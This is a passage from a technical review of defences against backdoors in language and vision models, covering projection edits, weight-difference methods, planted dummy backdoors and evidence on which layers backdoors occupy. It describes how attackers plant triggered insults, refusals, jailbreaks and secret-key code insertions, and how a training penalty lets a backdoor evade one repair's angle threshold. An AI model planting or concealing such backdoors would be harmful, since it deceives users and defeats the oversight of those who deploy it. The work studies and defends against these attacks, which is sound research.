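W′ = W − b bᵀW

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and b = (0.6, 0.8). Then

bᵀW = (0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1, 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 3) = (2, 3)

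The matrix b bᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4), so W′ has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). The table shows the effect on three inputs.

| Input | Output before | Amount along b | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (3, −2) | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The first input behaves like a triggered one. Its output lies entirely along b, so the projection removes all of it. The second input's output is perpendicular to b, so it does not change. The third input is the worrying case, because an ordinary input whose output lies partly along b loses that part.

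Projection blocks the same output direction for every input, whereas the rank-one edit for image classifiers targets one input direction. The damage from projection therefore depends on what else the model uses that output direction for.

### NEEDLE: estimating the direction

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) use a method called NEEDLE to apply projection to chat models. The defender must already know the trigger and where it goes in the prompt.

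The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a triggered copy of each, and lets the model answer all 200. At each layer, the defender averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. This gives a mean μᵗ for triggered prompts and μᵒ for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction is their difference, without the part that points along μᵒ:

δ = μᵗ − μᵒ

b = δ − (μᵒ · δ / ‖μᵒ‖²) μᵒ, rescaled to length 1

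Each layer gets its own backdoor direction b. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) found that using a separate direction for each matrix of a LoRA adapter worked better than using one shared direction, although brief retraining restored the backdoor.

Averaging over the whole answer was important. When Kim and colleagues estimated b at the last token of the prompt and projected it out, one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B kept an ASR of 100%. When they instead averaged over all the answer's tokens, plain projection reduced the ASR to 5.5%.

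A backdoor that makes the model refuse requires a different comparison. Because the triggered answers are refusals, the difference between them and ordinary answers would mostly measure refusal. The defender instead feeds the model the same ordinary answer after the prompt with and without the trigger, so that only the trigger differs.

### Why plain projection harms refusals

The 5.5% came from a backdoor that makes Gemma insult the user. Plain projection in layers 12 to 34 removed most of it, but the share of dangerous requests that received a harmful answer rose 14 points from an already high 47.5%.

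Kim and colleagues trace this to an overlap between the backdoor and refusal. They define a refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activity when it refuses harmful requests and when it complies. For the insult backdoor, the cosine between b and this direction averaged only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen3-4B. But refusal seems to involve several directions, so they took 100 pairs of refused and answered requests and found the three main directions in which the pairs differed from the average. They combined these with the first direction to form a four-dimensional refusal subspace. Its overlap with b was 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen.

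They also tested whether the subspace causes refusals, using requests that Gemma had refused 95% of the time. Removing the first direction from the activity of one layer lowered refusals to 48%, and removing all four lowered them to 18%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction removal lowered them to between 56% and 81%. The extra directions therefore matter for refusal, although part of the drop comes simply from disturbing the model.

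Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRA-Patch* that backdoored adapters also turn a model's refusal direction further from its original position than a clean adapter does. Some change is unsurprising, however, because their backdoors switch refusals off.

### NEEDLE: editing around refusal

NEEDLE removes the output along b without changing the output along the refusal directions. Let the columns of R be the four refusal directions. The edit uses only the part of b that lies outside them:

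u = b − R Rᵀb

W′ = W − u bᵀW / ‖u‖²

In the two-dimensional example, suppose r = (1, 0) is the only refusal direction. Then u = (0, 0.8), and W′ has the rows (2, 1) and (−1.5, −0.75). The first row, which determines the output along r, is unchanged. The triggered input (1, 1) now gives (3, −2.25), which has no component along b and the same component along r as before.

The protection makes the edit larger by a factor of 1/‖u‖, which is 1.25 here. The more b overlaps with the refusal subspace, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit. If b lies entirely inside that subspace, u is zero and the formula is undefined.

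Protecting each matrix separately is not quite enough. After an edit to layer 12, layer 13 receives different inputs, so its refusal activity can drift even if its own matrices treat refusal as they did before. NEEDLE therefore works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34:

1. Apply the protected projection to the layer's attention and feed-forward output matrices.
2. Run a fixed set of prompts and answers through the partly repaired model, and measure how far refusal activity after this layer has drifted from its original value.
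3. Fit a further small change to the feed-forward output matrix that cancels the drift. The fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and it uses only output directions at right angles to b, so it cannot restore the backdoor direction.
4. Move to the next layer.

The next table compares versions of the method on Gemma's insult backdoor. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

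| Version | ASR | Rise in harmful answers | Relative loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 5.5% | 14.0 points | 0.3% |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 points | 0.7% |
| Four directions protected, no drift correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points | −0.3% |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 5.8 points | 0.2% |
| Full NEEDLE, all 34 layers | 0% | 2.1 points | 4.1% |

Protecting four directions accounts for most of the improvement. The drift correction reduces harm by another 0.9 percentage points, or six or seven of the 749 test requests, so the evidence for that step is weak. Editing every layer removes the backdoor completely but reduces capability much more. Chen and colleagues also protected the lower layers in ProtoPurify, a choice these results support.

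### Results on six attacks

Kim and colleagues planted three behaviours: an insult, a refusal, and a fake secret key inserted into code. They combined these with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. The table compares NEEDLE with overwrite fine-tuning, which adds the trigger to 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. Both methods need the trigger.

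| Behaviour and trigger | Gemma: before | Gemma: NEEDLE | Gemma: overwrite | Qwen: before | Qwen: NEEDLE | Qwen: overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Refusal, word | 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code, word | 98.5% | 0% | 84.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
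| Code, year | 98.5% | 0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

NEEDLE's average ASR is 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, compared with about 29% and 30% for overwrite fine-tuning. The code-injection backdoor accounts for all of that gap. Overwrite fine-tuning had the lower ASR in seven of the other eight cases. The code-injection comparison gave NEEDLE an advantage, because the defender estimated the direction from coding prompts but trained the overwrite version on general instructions. This backdoor appears only on coding requests, so overwrite fine-tuning might do far better with coding examples.

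NEEDLE's advantage is clearer in its side effects. On the four refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE increased them by 2 to 9. Those backdoors are also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, because the planted behaviour uses the same activity that the edit protects. On ordinary prompts, NEEDLE changed the models' next-token probabilities much less than any of the four rival methods did, and it reduced the models' capability by less than 1% on average.

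The method also worked on insult backdoors planted by full fine-tuning instead of a LoRA adapter, reducing ASR to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, it reduced ASR to 0.5%. None of the attackers tried to evade this kind of repair.

### OrthoPurify: comparing directions in the weights

A defender who has the base model can look for backdoor directions in the weights without knowing the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. They found that the strongest directions in the difference corresponded to newly learned behaviours, including backdoors, and used those directions to monitor models at run time.

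Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind logit-margin repulsion and the adaptive rank-one edit, use a similar comparison for repair in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. Their method, OrthoPurify, is for models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. This network is also called an adapter, but it is not a LoRA adapter. In the main experiments, the attacker trains only this network.

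For each matrix, the defender subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspicious ones to get the update ΔW, applies singular value decomposition as in ProtoPurify, and keeps the input directions of the ten strongest components. To find out which of these directions ordinary training would also have produced, the defender fine-tunes the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and extracts ten directions from that update too.

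A training run this short is enough because the main directions settle long before the model has finished learning. After two steps, the suspicious directions found with this reference had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

### Principal angles

Comparing the two sets of ten vectors one by one would be misleading, since many different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. Principal angles compare the spaces instead. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of V and V_ref are the suspicious and reference directions, one decomposition gives all the angles:

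VᵀV_ref = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) Qᵀ

For example, suppose the suspicious directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the reference directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.98). The product VᵀV_ref is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.2, so the angles are 0° and about 78°. Clean training also uses the first suspicious direction but barely uses the second.

OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as part of the backdoor. It collects them in a matrix D = VP_s, where P_s contains the matching columns of P, and projects them out of the update:

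W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

In the example, D is the single direction (0, 1, 0), so the repair sets the second column of ΔW to zero. For an input along that direction, the repaired matrix gives the same output as the pretrained one. NEEDLE removes an output direction from the whole matrix, including any part of it that served a purpose in the original model, whereas OrthoPurify removes input directions from the update alone. ProtoPurify identifies the parts of the update to remove by their resemblance to known backdoors, and OrthoPurify by their difference from clean training.

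### Results and what the directions do

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models and two tasks. The table shows averages over the attacks. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely captions match human-written ones and can exceed 100.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after OrthoPurify | Clean score before | Clean score after OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
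| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 96.0% | 26.9% | 0% | 120.8 | 126.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | 99.1% | 43.7% | 0% | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | 97.5% | 47.2% | 0% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions | 99.0% | 51.9% | 0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

The attack success rate was zero in all 24 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the planted phrase, "you have been hacked lol". The largest drop on clean questions was 8.8 points, for one attack on LLaVA. The researchers show examples of good captions for triggered pictures but do not score them.

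LLaVA's adapter has only two layers, so the main results on LLaVA provide little evidence about repairs that span a whole network. In a more relevant test, the attacker fine-tuned all seven billion of LLaVA's parameters, and OrthoPurify still reduced the ASR of both attacks tested from 100% to 0%.

With ten directions per matrix, the 50° rule selected between three and seven directions for each attack on LLaVA's captions. Removing the same number of random directions from the top ten left an average ASR of 37% to 71%, depending on the attack, so the choice of directions matters. Keeping only the selected directions from the update gave a low ASR. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, these directions are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient, because the backdoor also relies on directions used for the ordinary task.

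The rule also selected directions in clean models, so a large angle does not prove that a direction belongs to a backdoor. Removing those directions improved three of the four clean scores but lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.0% to 66.9%.

### The angle threshold

Any threshold from 30° to 70° gave an ASR of zero against four ordinary attacks. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat the default threshold. Yang and colleagues simulated such an attacker by adding a training penalty on changes outside the directions that clean training uses, which makes the angles smaller.

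| Strength of the attacker's penalty | ASR, no repair | ASR, 50° threshold | ASR, 30° threshold | ASR, 20° threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 50°, even a mild penalty on the angles lets the backdoor survive the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° makes the repair work at every penalty strength tested, and a penalty strong enough to shrink the angles further destroys the backdoor even without the repair. The effect of the lower threshold on caption scores ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 9.

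Yang and colleagues advise defenders to lower the threshold as far as clean performance allows. This is sensible, but clean performance doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone, so a defender who sees good scores at 50° has no obvious reason to go lower. Lowering the threshold also discards more of what the model learned in fine-tuning. LLaVA could already describe pictures before fine-tuning, so it had little to lose. Performance could drop more on a task that the pretrained model cannot do.

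### What the defender must know

| | NEEDLE | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Required, with its place in the prompt | Not required |
| Pretrained weights | Not required | Required |
| Data | 100 ordinary prompts, and 200 answers to harmful prompts, half of them refusals | 64 clean examples of the task |
| Extra training | None | Eight steps on a copy of the pretrained weights |
| Matrices edited | Attention and feed-forward outputs in layers 12–34 | Every matrix that the attacker may have fine-tuned |

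The clean examples for OrthoPurify don't have to match the attacker's data closely. References trained on images from another dataset, or on a different task, still reduced the ASR of two attacks to zero, though caption scores fell by up to 10 points for the patch attack.

NEEDLE suits a defender who has seen the backdoor triggered but has no earlier copy of the model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model has access to the earlier copy but has not seen the backdoor triggered, and can use OrthoPurify. Neither method helps if the attacker trained the model from scratch and the trigger is still secret.

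## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Most methods for locating a backdoor compare a network's activity with and without the trigger. Activation patching, the rank-one edit, SafeSeek and NEEDLE all need triggered inputs, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify don't need triggered inputs, but they do need the weights the attacker started from. Searching for the trigger is harder in text than in pictures, because words can't be changed in small steps and the defender may not know what output to search for. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) combined a simulated trigger with overwrite fine-tuning, but the defender had to know the answer the attacker had planted.

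In several papers from 2025 and 2026, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, expecting the removal to weaken the attacker's backdoor too. This can only work if the two backdoors depend on some of the same parts of the model.

### Dummy backdoors

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this mainly on jailbreak backdoors. The repair consists of two short rounds of LoRA training:

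1. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer, and on 200 without it, each with a refusal. This plants the dummy.
2. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

The attacker's trigger was a long random string, a Shakespearean writing style or a particular sentence structure. The defender's data contained none of these.

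| Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.8% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
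| Qwen2.5-7B | Structure | 74.7% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.8% | 0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Structure | 54.5% | 0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

The repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of utility, although Mistral lost 10% to 13% of its MT-Bench score.

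Ordinary safety training explains only part of the result. The second round does teach the model to refuse, but fine-tuning the backdoored Llama on harmful requests with refusals, without a dummy, left an ASR of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers. The second round was not tested on its own, which would show whether planting the dummy matters or whether training on requests that contain an odd word is enough. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" produced harmful answers to a third of requests before the defender planted anything, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger, so that backdoor evidently responded to strange words in general. The other two backdoors responded to "BadMagic" much less, at 9% and 5%, and the repair worked on them as well.

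Some of the attack success rate (ASR) for style triggers, such as the Shakespearean one, may come from the rewriting itself rather than the backdoor. Rewriting requests in a biblical style got past refusals 72% to 86% of the time in models whose backdoors had nothing to do with style.

A trainer who suspects poisoned data can mix the dummy examples into the training set instead, so the model learns both backdoors together. In this setting, one dummy removed three unknown backdoors at once, and the method left an ASR of 3% or less on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also raised Llama's accuracy on triggered maths problems from 2% to 70.5% after a backdoor had made the model get them wrong.

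Transfer largely failed when the behaviours differed. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model start its answers with "You are stupid", then removed it from models with a jailbreak backdoor. The dummy's ASR fell to 2% or less, but the jailbreak's ASR fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, and in Mistral it rose slightly, to 83.8%. The defender can therefore work without knowing the trigger, but still has to guess what behaviour the attacker planted. Planting several dummies with different behaviours might help, but nobody has tested this.

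### Transfer between behaviours

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found transfer between different behaviours. They studied six base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a string of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

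The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. A control run on text without triggers left the backdoors working, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause. No removal lowered this model's score on any of three benchmarks by more than 0.5 points.

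Fixed sentences were the exception, since their attack success rate stayed near 100% after any of the other six backdoors was removed. Removing "BOB" barely affected the French backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors as a defence but did not test the full procedure. The closest evidence comes from Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added others, including a lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the attack success rate of both original backdoors, which is the effect a defender would want.

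All the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. To check this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The researchers attribute the weak transfer to the choice of pair, but one pair is too few to settle the question.

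### Overwriting the attacker's answer

Locphylax, the method of Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Backdoor Collapse*, replaces the attacker's planted answer before removing it. This is a different team from the one behind neuron weight change. The defender plants two triggers that both produce "What can I say", and adds a clustering loss that pulls the model's activity on them together:

clustering loss = Σₖ average over inputs with trigger k of [ ‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖² ]

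Here h is the final layer's activity on one input, and μ₁ and μ₂ are its averages for the two known triggers. After this training, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", although the defender never used that trigger. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly on clean inputs and on inputs with the two known triggers.

In the main test, the models judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the attacker's trigger made them put "Aha" before the answer. The table averages results over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. Fine-mixing, a competing method, blends the suspect weights with clean pretrained ones.

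| Model | ASR before | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-mixing | After Locphylax | Clean accuracy before | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The abstract gives an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but this is the mean of the three Locphylax figures above, all from the film reviews. MMLU scores rose by 0.5 points on average.

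Lin and colleagues also tested the method on BadEdit and on jailbreak backdoors that attackers had planted by corrupting human-preference training. ASR ended at 8.25% or less. The method did not clearly fail to transfer in any of these tests, even between a fixed phrase and a jailbreak, where the dummy method had failed. One likely reason is that if the defender's data contain harmful requests, the correct answers are refusals, so the second stage trains the model directly against the jailbreak. The film-review test also favours the method, because the attacker's and defender's behaviours both put a fixed phrase at the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues found that without the clustering loss, the defender's planted answer only partly replaced the attacker's.

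### Using planted backdoors to locate the unknown one

A defender can also use planted backdoors to choose which parts of a model to repair. ProtoPurify does this by planting them in the clean public model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant them in copies of the suspect model instead:

1. Take 500 ordinary instructions with their answers. Make a second version of each with a new trigger and a planted answer, for example "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
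2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on both versions, and a control copy on the ordinary version only.
3. Subtract the control's weights from the other copy's. Both copies started with the attacker's backdoor, so it largely cancels out, and the difference Δ reflects what the new backdoor changed.
4. Do this six times with different instructions, triggers and answers.
5. Score every feed-forward channel, and reset the highest-scoring ones to random values. If the defender can change only a LoRA adapter, zero the matching parts of it.
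6. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

The score of channel j is

sⱼ = average over i of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average over pairs (i, l) of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ))

The first term is large when planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large when different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. The table shows three invented channels and two planted backdoors.

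| Channel | Size of each change | Cosine between the changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.059 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.019 |

The method resets the same percentage of channels in every layer, so it chooses which channels to reset but not which layers to target. For Llama-2-7B, it resets 3% of the feed-forward channels. The results below are averages over five attacks. The backdoor made the model produce either an insult or an unwarranted refusal.

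| Model and behaviour | ASR before | ASR after, all weights editable | ASR after, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, insult | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 87.7% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 57.8% | 3.6% | 5.6% |

Two of the five insult attacks barely worked even before repair, which lowers those starting averages. The hardest case was refusals in the 13B model, where fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 61.8%.

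Li and Kim measured ordinary performance after repairing one insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B. When the repair could change all the weights, the average score on eight multiple-choice tasks rose from 62.8% to 64.6%, compared with 66.3% for a clean model. MT-Bench rose from 3.5 to 5.7, compared with 6.3 for the clean model. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 13.6% to 17.6%, still well below the clean model's 23.0%. Repairing only the adapter gave a GSM8K score of 20.9%.

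The defender still needs some prior knowledge of what the backdoor makes the model do. Channels that Li and Kim chose using planted insults reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of four other insult attacks to 5% or less. Against a refusal backdoor, the same channels reduced ASR only from 98.8% to 84.3%, while channels chosen for refusals reduced it to 7.5%.

The right settings also varied by model. In Mistral with only the adapter editable, the method had to suppress attention heads as well as feed-forward channels. Suppressing two heads left ASR at 53%, and suppressing eight left it at 8%. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not tell that two heads were too few.

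### Do different backdoors use the same machinery?

Iwahana and colleagues compared the trigger-activated changes of different jailbreak backdoors in the same model. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds. This could reflect similar outputs, since both triggers make the model comply. The researchers therefore added a suffix, found by automated search, that makes the model comply without a backdoor. On 16 requests where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors' changes resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. But the model had learned both backdoors in a single training run, which may have led it to use one mechanism for both. The successful repairs of models that already had a backdoor are better evidence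 for the case a defender faces.

Bouger and colleagues looked at the removals instead. For each attention head and feed-forward block c, they measured d(c), the average distance between its activity before and after a removal, on texts containing the trigger of backdoor b. They then compared the removal of b with the removal of another backdoor, b′:

CASD = Σ_c | d_b′(c) − d_b(c) |

Cross activation shift distance (CASD) is small when the two removals change each component by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, its rank correlation with the remaining ASR of b averaged 0.93 across the eight backdoors, so b tended to stop working when the other removal produced a similar pattern of change.

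The correlation is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it seems. CASD compares only the sizes of changes, so two removals that change a head in opposite directions can have a CASD of zero. The correlation also pools successive steps of training runs that all begin with a high CASD and a working backdoor. And if removing b′ disables b, the model's output on b's trigger changes, so its internal activity must change too. A low CASD could therefore be a result of the transfer rather than its cause.

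The clustering in Locphylax has a similar explanation. Lin and colleagues plotted activity with t-SNE, which places similar points near each other on a flat map. The known and unknown triggers clustered together in the final layer but showed no clear pattern in the middle layers. Some clustering in the final layer is to be expected, because its activity directly determines the next word and all the triggers produced the same answer.

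The ablation results are more informative. The ablations made single attention heads in a jailbreak model spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens. Before the defender planted anything, ablating heads in layers 5 and 11 cut the attacker's ASR by 97% on average. After planting, it cut ASR by only about 20% in those layers but by 96% in layer 7. Planting had apparently moved the attacker's trigger onto a different pathway. Locphylax may therefore create a shared mechanism where little was shared before. A defender who located the backdoor before planting would then look in the wrong layers.

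Li and Kim's score combines the size and alignment of the changes that planted backdoors make to each channel, so the two criteria can be tested separately. For a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, choosing channels by alignment alone left an ASR of 77.0%, while choosing them by size alone left 10.3%. The combined score left 10.7%, with slightly better ordinary performance. Different backdoors may therefore use many of the same channels without changing them in the same way.

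An attacker who expects this kind of defence could try to build a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the likely dummies. Both Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither team tested it.

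## Are backdoors confined to a few layers or spread over many?

A defender who edits one layer assumes the backdoor is in that layer, while NEEDLE's edits to 23 layers make sense only if many layers contribute. Both sides can cite experiments, but these often measure different things: which weights the attack changed, which parts the backdoor needs to work, or where the trigger leaves a readable signature. These locations can differ within a single network. For example, if layer 3 recognises the trigger patch and layer 15 turns it into a high score for "airplane", the signature may be readable in every layer from 3 to 15, even if the layers in between only pass it along.

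### Evidence that a few parts are enough

Some of the clearest evidence for compact backdoors comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, component attribution via regression (COAR), estimates the contribution of each filter from a large number of random ablations. On a ResNet-18 with 2,306 components, they zeroed a random tenth of the filters and measured the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. They repeated this 50,000 times, then fitted a linear model for each picture:

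margin after ablation ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over the filters still on

A negative wᵢ means that filter i pushes the network towards a wrong answer.

Ablating filters in random groups can reveal backups that one-at-a-time ablation misses. Suppose filters A and B both detect the patch, and the margin on a patched frog is −4 if either is on and +2 if both are off. Zeroing either one alone changes nothing. But about a tenth of the random ablations that remove A also remove B, so the average margin is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 2 = −3.4 without A and −4 with it. The regression therefore gives A a weight of about −0.6, and B the same. When Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the filters in an ImageNet ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on ablating one filter at a time. Conductance, the attribution that satisfies completeness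 in every hidden layer, predicted the effects of ablation poorly in all three networks they tested.

For the backdoor experiment, they put a blue square on half of the airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the labels correct. Adding the square to test pictures cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to score each filter:

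τᵢ = (mean wᵢ on patched pictures − mean wᵢ on clean pictures) / standard error of the difference

Zeroing the 25 filters with the lowest scores, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on patched pictures to 84% and changed clean accuracy by no more than one point.

This is good evidence that the backdoor depended on a small number of filters, though it comes from one network and one trigger. It is weaker evidence about layers, because 25 filters could all be in one layer or be spread over every convolutional layer.

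Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on clean data, then trained a copy further on poisoned data. When they replaced individual layers of the poisoned network with the clean versions, the backdoor kept working unless they replaced the first fully connected layer. Copying only that layer into the clean network made the backdoor work there too. They also found small sets of critical layers in ResNet-18 and VGG19. They expect deeper layers to matter more, because shallow layers learn simple features such as edges.

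Starting the poisoned copy from a finished classifier may have favoured a backdoor confined to a few layers, because the copy had little else left to learn. A network trained on poisoned data from the start learns its ordinary task and the backdoor together, and might spread the backdoor across its layers differently.

An attacker who edits weights directly can confine a backdoor even more tightly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that changes fewer than ten neurons, all in a language model's last feed-forward block. In one eight-billion-parameter model, it changed seven of the block's more than 12,000 neurons. A detector built by an AI agent without a clean reference model flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 had been edited, only about 1% of the flagged models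 would contain the backdoor.

Lazarus shows that a backdoor can fit in one layer, but the attacker chose that layer, so the result is little evidence of where backdoors form when a model is trained on poisoned data. The evidence from poisoned language models is mixed. Yu and colleagues claim that ablating about 3% of attention heads cuts attack success by over 90%, but this held in only two of their six cases.

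### Triggers that affect many layers

Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that spread the backdoor signature over several layers or into global statistics of the image. The trigger might be a slight warping of the whole image, extra energy in certain frequency bands, or a style such as realistic makeup on a face. Warping changes mid-level feature maps across many layers. A defender who scans one layer, or looks for a few unusual neurons, may therefore miss the backdoor. More generally, attackers can try to ensure that no layer stands out. Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining signals from several layers with checks on image frequencies and on where the model came from.

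This is a good argument against scanning only one layer, but it does not show that the backdoor's weights are spread out. A trigger can cover the whole picture and still depend on very few neurons. For example, a colour tint changes every pixel, but a single channel that responds to overall colour could detect it.

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for detecting triggered pictures while a classifier is in use. The method computes how much each feature in a layer contributes to the prediction and checks whether the pattern of contributions is unusual. If so, it takes the features whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the layer's average and inserts their values into the same layer for 100 clean pictures. If at least half of the clean pictures switch to the suspicious class, the method flags the original picture.

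The insertion step resembles activation patching and tests whether the selected features are sufficient. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above the average, so a successful detection means that a minority of the layer's features could transfer the backdoor to other images.

The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the method caught when it used only the input pixels and when it used intermediate layers.

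| Trigger | Input pixels | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (3 × 3 pixels) | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Larger patch (8 × 8 pixels) | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Pattern spread over the picture | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 0% | 98.8% |

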